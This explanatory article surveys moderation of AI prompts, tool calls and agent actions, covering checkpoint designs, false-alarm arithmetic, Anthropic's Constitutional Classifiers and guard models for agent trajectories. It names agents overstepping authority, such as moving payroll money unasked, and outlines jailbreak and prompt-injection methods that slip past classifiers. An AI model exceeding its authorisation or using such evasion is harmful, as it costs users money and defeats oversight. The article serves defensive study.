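# Content moderation of AI prompts, tool calls and agent actions: new ways to attack it and how platforms respond

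## How moderating an AI system differs from moderating posts

Content moderation means deciding, under written rules, what an online service allows, blocks, limits or reports. It developed to handle the text, pictures and videos that people post on social networks and forums. Companies that run AI systems now apply it to material that is mostly never published. A user or developer sends an AI model a prompt, and the model produces an output, such as text, code, an image or a document. Many models also work as agents, which carry out a task in steps by using tools to search the web, run programs, send mail and spend money on a user's behalf. Any of those steps can do harm, so a company may want to check any of them.

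To moderate posts, a platform publishes rules and uses software to screen what people upload. The software includes hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, and classifiers, which are models that sort items into classes such as "allow" and "block". Users report what the software misses, human reviewers look at doubtful cases, the platform removes the post or leaves it up, and the author can appeal. Almost all major social networks now use classifiers as the first line of moderation, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data. On Reddit, user reports and a pattern-matching filter feed one queue, which each community's moderators work through, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025).

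In the European Union, much of this is law. According to the text from the Council of the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their rules and report indicators of how often their automated tools err. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post, and they may not leave appeals to software alone. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, since people appeal the decisions they think are wrong.

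*Moderating AI and moderating with AI* (Willner, 2024) argues that nearly everything about moderating posts carries over to AI. Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, says the hard part of moderation is sorting items consistently, whatever the rules are. When twelve Facebook employees with a year's experience classified child abuse material without conferring, they agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner describes controlling a chatbot as applying the same sorting to its prompts and outputs, and says "it's all the same stuff". That was a fair description of chatbots in early 2024, but it fits agents much less well, as the task below shows.

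### One task, from prompt to output

A bookkeeper might ask an agent to find the plumber's invoice in the office mail, compare it with the quote and pay it. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request to run something outside the model, and the surrounding software carries out the search. The software then adds the tool result, here the text of some emails, to the model's input. The model uses this input to decide its next step, and it continues making tool calls until it sends the bookkeeper a closing message. The task's trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, in order.

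Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for checks on agents, has eight points at which a check can sit. Applied to the invoice, they look like this:

| Point | What happens in the task | What a check has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The agent loads its mail and payment tools | Settings, list of tools | The task |
| Prompt | The bookkeeper asks for the payment | The user's words | Everything the agent will read or do |
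| Before a model step | The software sends the model the request and the mail so far | The full material for that step | The model's response |
| After a model step | The model proposes what to do next | The proposal, before anything acts on it | The consequences |
| Tool call | The agent requests a payment | The tool's name, the amount, the account number | The reason for the payment, unless the software supplies it |
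| Tool result | Emails come back from the search | Their text, before the model reads it | What the model will do with it |
| Output | The agent reports that it has paid | The closing message | Any chance to stop the payment |
| Shut-down | The session ends | The whole trajectory | Any chance to prevent harm |

Several kinds of check can go in these places. Some are fixed rules, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum. Others are classifiers, or guard models, which are separate models used only to assess another model's inputs, outputs or actions. A person can also approve the step. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, regardless of how a particular request is judged.

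The payment call shows why location alone is not enough. It contains an amount and an account number, neither of which is objectionable. Only comparing it with the invoice, the quote and the bookkeeper's request could reveal that the account belongs to somebody else. Microsoft similarly complains that classifiers often receive isolated text without the context the agent has built up. In its example, an agent uses an access token for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary, which is harmless unless the agent has read a confidential document earlier in the same session.

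Giving the check the whole trajectory would remedy this, but it would also expose the check to any hostile text in the emails. One monitor tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) receives the user's request and the agent's actions but no tool results, so it never reads anything an attacker has planted in those results. It also has to judge a payment without seeing the invoice.

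Coverage also has gaps. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers checks on the prompt, tool call, tool result and output, but the tool call and tool result checks are still in preview. An agent's settings completely replace those of its underlying model, so if a developer sets a violence filter only on the agent's input and output, its tool calls aren't scanned for violence, however strict the model's own filter was. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, similarly warns that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. It recommends putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

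### What changes when nothing is published

Posts usually go up before anyone reviews them. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes trust and safety work as historically reactive, with platforms removing what users had flagged. A platform that makes a mistake can take the post down a day later or restore it. An AI company has to decide before the answer appears or the tool runs, usually while someone is waiting. OpenAI lets developers run a check before the model starts, which adds delay, or alongside it, which is faster but lets the model begin work that the check may then reject. Running the check alongside the model may be acceptable for an answer on a screen, but not for a payment or a deleted folder. For such steps, OpenAI's guide recommends that the agent pause until a person or a set policy approves.

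Checking early also takes away hash matching, one of the best tools platforms have, because a freshly generated answer has no earlier copy to match. Hash matching works because the same files keep circulating. Kelley and colleagues report that one shared database of violent extremist material held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024, covering about 408,000 distinct items.

Posts also have readers who can report what the software misses. In a private exchange with an AI system, the only other party is the user, who will not report an answer they set out to get and may not notice that an agent has quietly sent a file somewhere. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that moderation of generative AI is still likely to work better than moderation of social media, because one company controls both the generation of content and the check on it. This argument has some merit for answers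 shown on a screen, but controlling the output doesn't tell a company what its checks missed. Without readers' reports, it has to look for those failures itself.

The law also distinguishes published content from private prompts. The EU's Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, and its duty to hear appeals applies to such platforms. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier, but as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. A person whose private prompt is blocked therefore cannot count on the appeal that an author has when a platform removes a post.

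The wording of an agent's command often doesn't show whether it is harmful. The same command to delete a folder can be routine if the folder is the user's scratch space and disastrous if it holds a client's records. The decision depends on the effect of the action and whether the user had the authority to order it. For security testing, where professionals attack systems with the owner's permission, OpenAI tells developers to compare each proposed action with the written terms of the job: the target, the tool's arguments, the identity in use and the agreed dates.

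Much of what people ask AI systems for can help both attackers and defenders. Code that tries thousands of passwords on a login page can help a company test its own defences or help an attacker break in. Moderators of posts face a milder form of this problem, for instance with slurs that a group has reclaimed. Blocking by topic is a crude solution that fails quickly. Willner recalled that early ChatGPT would not give users facts about sharks because its makers had trained it to avoid violence.

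### Four sources of trouble

Malicious users are the source of harm most similar to what moderators of posts already deal with. Such a user may try a jailbreak, which is input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Checks on prompts and outputs are mainly meant to stop such attempts. But a patient user can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, so companies also rely on account-level enforcement, which acts on a user's pattern of behaviour over time rather than on a single message.

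In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it will read. For example, a bookkeeper's prompt could be harmless while an email the agent reads contains the planted instructions. The aim is often data exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere its owner did not approve. A check can look for the planted text in the tool result or for an unusual tool call that follows from it.

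The supplier of a harmful tool can intervene even earlier, before anyone types a prompt. Users extend their agents with skills, which are packages of instructions that sometimes include code. A harmful skill's instructions look legitimate because the user chose to install it, and its code may do things that never appear as a tool call. It therefore makes sense to check skills before installation or, failing that, at start-up.

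Finally, an agent can do damage without an attacker. It may make a mistake, or it may take an overeager action, a step meant to help its user that goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, if the office account is short, the agent might move money from the payroll account to pay the plumber. A search for hostile text in that trajectory would find nothing, so the check has to compare the action with what the user authorized.

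Microsoft's list of risks has separate entries for attacks by the user, indirect attacks through content, and whether an agent keeps to its task, but none for harmful suppliers. These distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one risk can be useless or unjust for another. Asking the user to confirm a transfer guards well against an agent that exceeds its task, but a malicious user will simply confirm it. Suspending an account stops a malicious user, but after a prompt injection it punishes the victim.

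### Two error rates and a rare event

Every check that separates harmful items from harmless ones makes two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Its miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Operators also need to know the check's precision, which is the share of blocked items that were actually harmful. Precision can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how common harmful items are.

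An invented example makes the point. Suppose agents on some service take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and suppose the check has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 90 of the harmful actions and lets 10 through. It also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Of roughly 5,090 blocks, 90 are right, or 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful,

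precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Better detection of harm barely helps here. A check that caught every harmful action would make 100 correct blocks and the same 5,000 wrong ones, so less than 2% of its blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct at the original miss rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless actions.

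Published tests tend to obscure this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors, given an attacked and a harmless trajectory at random, ranks the attacked one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. But they calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detector is simple and the trajectories are synthetic, so a real service would see a different ratio, but there too the share of alerts that are false will rise as attacks become rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows the same pattern for agents that merely fail at their tasks. In its test data, 87% of runs were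 failures, and precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was about 97% or higher. If only 1% of runs were failures, its main detector's precision would be about 6%.

False alarms affect people who did nothing wrong, and they become more likely over the course of a task. If the hypothetical check runs on each of 100 tool calls, and its errors are independent, a harmless task has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block. Users who see repeated false warnings come to distrust the monitor and respond less to later ones, as *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes from earlier research, so correct warnings become less useful too.

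Designers therefore spend much of their effort on keeping harmless work away from the strictest check. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security system for agents, gives an idea of what is at stake. With a classifier applied to every type of action, it blocked 18 of 50 legitimate ones, 14 of them because the classifier had learned from the text of prompt injections and misread ordinary file and mail operations. When the types that it tended to misread went to a second evaluator instead, the count fell to zero. (Zero in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of 5%, ten times that of the invented check.)

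The usual answer is to send only the suspicious cases to a slower, better check, but this helps less in practice than in theory. If a second check with the same error rates reviewed the 5,090 blocked actions and made mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 81 harmful actions and only about 25 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 76%, although 19 harmful actions would get through instead of 10. Real checks do worse because the harmless actions flagged by the first check are the ones that look odd, so the second is likely to flag them too. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless trajectories but 39% of harmless ones designed to be difficult.

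## Checking prompts and answers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. These guard models check what users ask and what Claude answers, and they cut an answer off if it breaks written rules. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can get around that training. Anthropic published a first version in early 2025 and a redesign in January 2026. The redesign is a useful test of whether a check that uses little compute, backed by one that uses more, works on real traffic.

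The system aims to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the main danger because an amateur trying to make such a weapon would need many detailed answers, so one leaked answer would be of little use. Nearly all of the answers would also have to be correct, because an amateur can't spot the wrong ones.

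### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper, gives a shorter example, allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting needless refusals. Without it, a classifier can easily block a whole topic, as early ChatGPT did with sharks.

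Sharma and colleagues then had a language model write the training examples. They used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary Claude model would decline to write the harmful examples. It wrote prompts in all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including attacks that run over several messages. The team added harmless queries written by contractors so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary requests look like.

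This method lets Anthropic respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect and label real cases. But because a model generates the examples, they may differ from what people actually write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the redesign, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

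The 2025 system used two classifiers trained on this material. The input classifier assessed the prompt. The output classifier assessed only the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as Claude produced it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. Users could therefore see the answer as it was produced instead of waiting for a check at the end.

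### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by red-teaming it, which means having people try to break it. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. This had to be a single approach that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Nobody succeeded, though the team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. One apparent success relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

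The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. Of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing cost by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

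People can adapt their attacks to a defence in ways that a fixed set of prompts can't. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants had done so by the end of the week, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

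Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers. Both points are fair, though a skilled person who finds a jailbreak can pass it on to an unskilled one.

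### Why separate checks failed

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. A user could scatter parts of a harmful request across harmless material so that no part would trigger the input classifier. A user could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by using innocent words for dangerous things. The output classifier checked the answer without the prompt needed to understand it. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen some of this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, but attackers still got past it.

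These methods tend to make the model's answers worse, because it has to work through a disguise. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An amateur who can't recognise errors would gain much less from such a model. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

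The redesign replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. It first reads the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did, and then reads the answer in small batches as Claude writes it. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise. A scattered request is also easier to catch once the model starts putting the pieces together. Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier without special training, by giving the existing input classifier the answers as well as the prompts.

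In red-teaming, the exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which people found serious weaknesses. But it cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Making the check cheap

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. But if it misses an attack, the larger classifier never checks it. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, but that its first check only detects whether the content concerns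 biology.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and was about as robust. Much of the saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but because it ran on everything, it accounted for about 77% of the total. To save much more, the team had to make the first stage use almost no compute.

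It did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use calculations Claude has already made. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe gives each number a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

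The difficulty lies in training the probe. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, but the probe has to make a judgement at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph, since it appears once under each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the error at each token t a weight:

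wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

In this formula, zₜ is the probe's score at token t before it is converted into a probability, and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. Errors at tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless with little penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty, which suits a system in which a single flag can end an answer. The team also averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word can't set off an alarm.

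The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all from people whose attempts had never been used as training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly the same rate as against a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone.

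The probe also adds information that a second ordinary classifier would not. Its scores overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's scores than those of two ordinary classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier therefore stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap only on jailbreak attempts, so it is evidence that the two miss different attacks but doesn't show whether they also raise different false alarms on ordinary traffic.

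Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, adds that probes are harder to fool because a prompt that tricks the model's final output can't easily control its internal activations. That is plausible, but replaying old attacks can't test it. People could adapt their attacks to the probe only during red-teaming of the finished system.

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding design in the series, and about 29 times less than the pair of separate classifiers. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

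### What the red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying outsiders to attack it, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. Participants had to make one strategy work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist built from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five questions. For the finished system, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack produced passing answers to all eight questions.

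| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Finished system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

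The new design clearly saves a lot of computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the comparison rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the rate found for the old pair of classifiers, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would have turned up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence of an improvement over the cascade is even weaker, because a system no better than the cascade would have done as well about half the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series of tests.

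Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody did, but that result requires success on all eight target questions, while a footnote in their paper requires only a majority. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, so it would count under the footnote's definition. Sharma and colleagues wrote of the "vast majority" of questions, which makes six out of eight a borderline case.

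A limited test also can't show that no such jailbreak exists. Anthropic's 2025 prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but a participant in the public demonstration then beat a later, less restrictive version within a week. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The finished system has a better first stage than that cascade, but its 1,736 hours of testing can't rule out the same outcome. The results suggest that the classifiers make a universal jailbreak hard to find, which still matters if most would-be attackers lack skill and patience.

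### What the refusal rate measures

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real requests without blocking any. The system would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of the requests that the probe sent on for a second check.

Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The figure covers all flagged traffic, including any real attacks, so the false positive rate should be slightly lower. The comparison with 0.38% is more doubtful, because that number came from a small sample in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with its two separate classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The finished system also refuses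 slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did, perhaps because it uses the probe to save compute.

Still, 0.05% is low, though most refusals could be mistaken because serious attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare. If they made up one exchange in 100,000, at most 2% of refusals would be correct. An occasional wrong refusal is acceptable when the aim is to protect against mass-casualty weapons. It would be harder to justify for lesser harms, where missing an attempt does less damage.

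These results also apply only to the fields that the classifiers cover. A constitution about weapons doesn't block fraud or harassment, which Anthropic has to handle through Claude's own training and other checks. The company could in principle write a constitution for any subject, but the line between allowed and forbidden requests is harder to draw where the same knowledge is useful for both, as in biology. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from 2026, has wider biology safeguards, and when they flag a request, the system falls back to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 revision to reduce false positives, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company expected users to see the biggest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means.

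### The classifiers on newer models

Outsiders have kept finding gaps in Claude's safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with each new model. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats these models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It therefore combines the classifiers with a bug bounty, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and controls on who can get an exemption. With these measures in place, it considers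 the risk of catastrophe low "but still not negligible". Anthropic has also adapted the probe-and-classifier design to requests for help with cyberattacks, but says it does not expect perfect robustness there.

How much the filters cover now varies by model. Anthropic (2026) reports in its summaries of the system cards that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same chemical and biological safeguards as the earlier Opus 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm.

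Some users' limits depend on who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, notes that the only difference between them is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. No classifier can distinguish a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner by the text alone if both type the same question.

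## Guard models built for chat, tested on records of tool use

Anthropic built its classifiers for its own service. Developers who run agents on other models often download an open guard model instead. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in 2023. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) credits it with pioneering the approach of further training a general-purpose language model to sort prompts and answers by type of harm. The developer supplies a list of harm categories and some text, and the guard returns "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, a newer guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, handles 119 languages and dialects and adds a middle class for controversial material, which a strict service can block and a permissive one can allow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the developer and explains its decision.

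Even on ordinary text with no tool use, these guards vary a lot in how much unsafe content they catch. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared several on material from four public datasets. A Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, catching about 84% of the unsafe content, while larger Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard models missed up to 75%.

### What makes a tool call hard to judge

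Agents usually write tool calls in a structured format such as JSON, where each value has a named field. A harmful call may contain nothing like the threats and insults that a chat guard was trained to detect.

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a failure that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact search returns a coworker, a college classmate and a gym trainer, all named Zhang Wei. The agent assumes that people mostly pay coworkers, so it sends the money to the coworker without asking the user. Only the search result shows the mistake. In longer records, such evidence may be a few lines among hundreds. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on condensing long trajectories for safety checks, gives gradual drift from the user's intent and hidden triggers as examples of problems with such sparse evidence.

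The AgentDoG team classifies each incident by asking where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Many earlier lists put prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side as two kinds of risk, although one is a cause and the other a result, so a single incident could belong under both. Applied to the bookkeeper's agent, the three questions separate two cases that end in the same kind of loss:

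| Question | Number of categories | Agent pays a fraudster named in a planted email | Agent takes money from payroll to pay the plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the risk come from? | 8 | Prompt injection through outside content | The agent's own reasoning |
| How does the agent fail? | 14 | It trusts a tool result without checking it | It acts without confirmation |
| What harm follows? | 10 | Financial | Financial |

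### Chat guards on whole trajectories

The AgentDoG paper tests guards on ATBench, a set of 500 invented trajectories, half of them safe and half unsafe, with about nine turns each. For each trajectory, software picked a source, a failure and a harm, and language models then wrote the user's request, the agent's steps and the tools' replies to match. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the closing message looks fine. If the agent notices a planted instruction and ignores it, the trajectory is safe, so a guard can't succeed just by searching for hostile text.

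Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe trajectories, Qwen3Guard 10.8% and Llama Guard 4 16.4%. None of the three raised a false alarm, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because they approved nearly everything. PolyGuard, another chat guard, caught 87.6%, but its scores imply that it also flagged 40% of the safe trajectories. The team's own guard, also called AgentDoG, caught 95.6% and flagged about 10% of the safe ones.

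AgentDoG had an advantage on the test because its training examples came from the same kind of software, although they used different tools. But it also did far better than the chat guards on R-Judge, an older test set, where it classified 91.8% of trajectories correctly, against 61.2% for Llama Guard 3 and 40.6% for Qwen3Guard. Its advantage over large general-purpose models is less clear. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on R-Judge, and Gemini 3 Flash beat AgentDoG with 95.2%.

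AgentDoG was much less reliable at explaining what had gone wrong. A version trained for diagnosis correctly identified the source of 82% of unsafe trajectories, the harm in 58% and the failure in only 32%. The best general-purpose models reached 42%, 38% and 22%. These labels could help an investigator decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable for choosing a remedy automatically. A successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), still assesses whole trajectories, and its training now includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

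### Single steps before they run

A review of the finished trajectory comes too late to stop the payment, so a guard has to judge each tool call before it runs, using the request and everything that has happened so far. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has a classifier that checks tool calls before they run. Mou and colleagues built a test for such checks by labelling individual tool calls from existing agent tests.

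Their results show that chat guards still work when the user asks for something harmful. On those tasks, Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the harmful steps and Qwen3Guard caught 85%. When the user's request was harmless but a third party had planted instructions, they caught 22% and 1.7%. The most likely explanation is that these guards react to the user's words, which are harmless when the planted instructions arrive in a tool result.

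Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, hides this failure. In the planted-instruction set, 868 of 1,220 steps were safe, so a guard that approved everything would have been right 71% of the time. Qwen3Guard was right 70.6% of the time. A more useful score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the harmful class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare chat guards with guards made for agents. The table gives F1 as a percentage, and the whole-trajectory figure is an average over three test sets.

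| Guard | Made for | Whole trajectories | Single steps, planted instructions | Single steps, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat | 19.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| AgentDoG | Whole trajectories | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| TS-Guard, from Mou and colleagues | Single steps | 58.4 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard | Both | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General use | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 |

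Llama Guard 3, the oldest guard in the table, has the best score on harmful requests. A platform could therefore reasonably keep a chat guard on the user's prompt and add an agent guard for the agent's steps, though it would get false alarms from both.

AgentDoG does much worse on single steps than on whole trajectories, seemingly because it labels too many safe examples unsafe. Zheng and colleagues found that it classified 98.8% of unsafe examples correctly but only 26.5% of safe ones. They also measured its accuracy on ATBench at 61.9%, while its makers had reported 92.8%. Different versions of the test set or different instructions to the guard might explain the gap, but scores from the two papers clearly don't belong in one ranking.

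StepGuard's training is meant to correct this suspicion. Zheng and colleagues generated groups of trajectories that are identical up to one risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it finds a safe way to continue. The label therefore depends on that step and not on the surrounding context. They also added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to treat a payment tool as a sign of danger.

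StepGuard, when placed in front of a working agent, cut the success rate of planted instructions by 77.3% on average across two test environments. The agent's success at its legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. In an environment built around harmful requests, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also dropped, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

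Many systems end the task after a flag. Mou and colleagues instead return the guard's explanation to the agent, which can then try another route. With this method, agents made 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average and completed about 10% more of their legitimate work while under attack. This makes sense when the user is the victim of planted instructions. But a malicious user might learn from the explanations, so I expect a careful operator would limit how much of them users can see.

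### Is the trouble the harm or the format?

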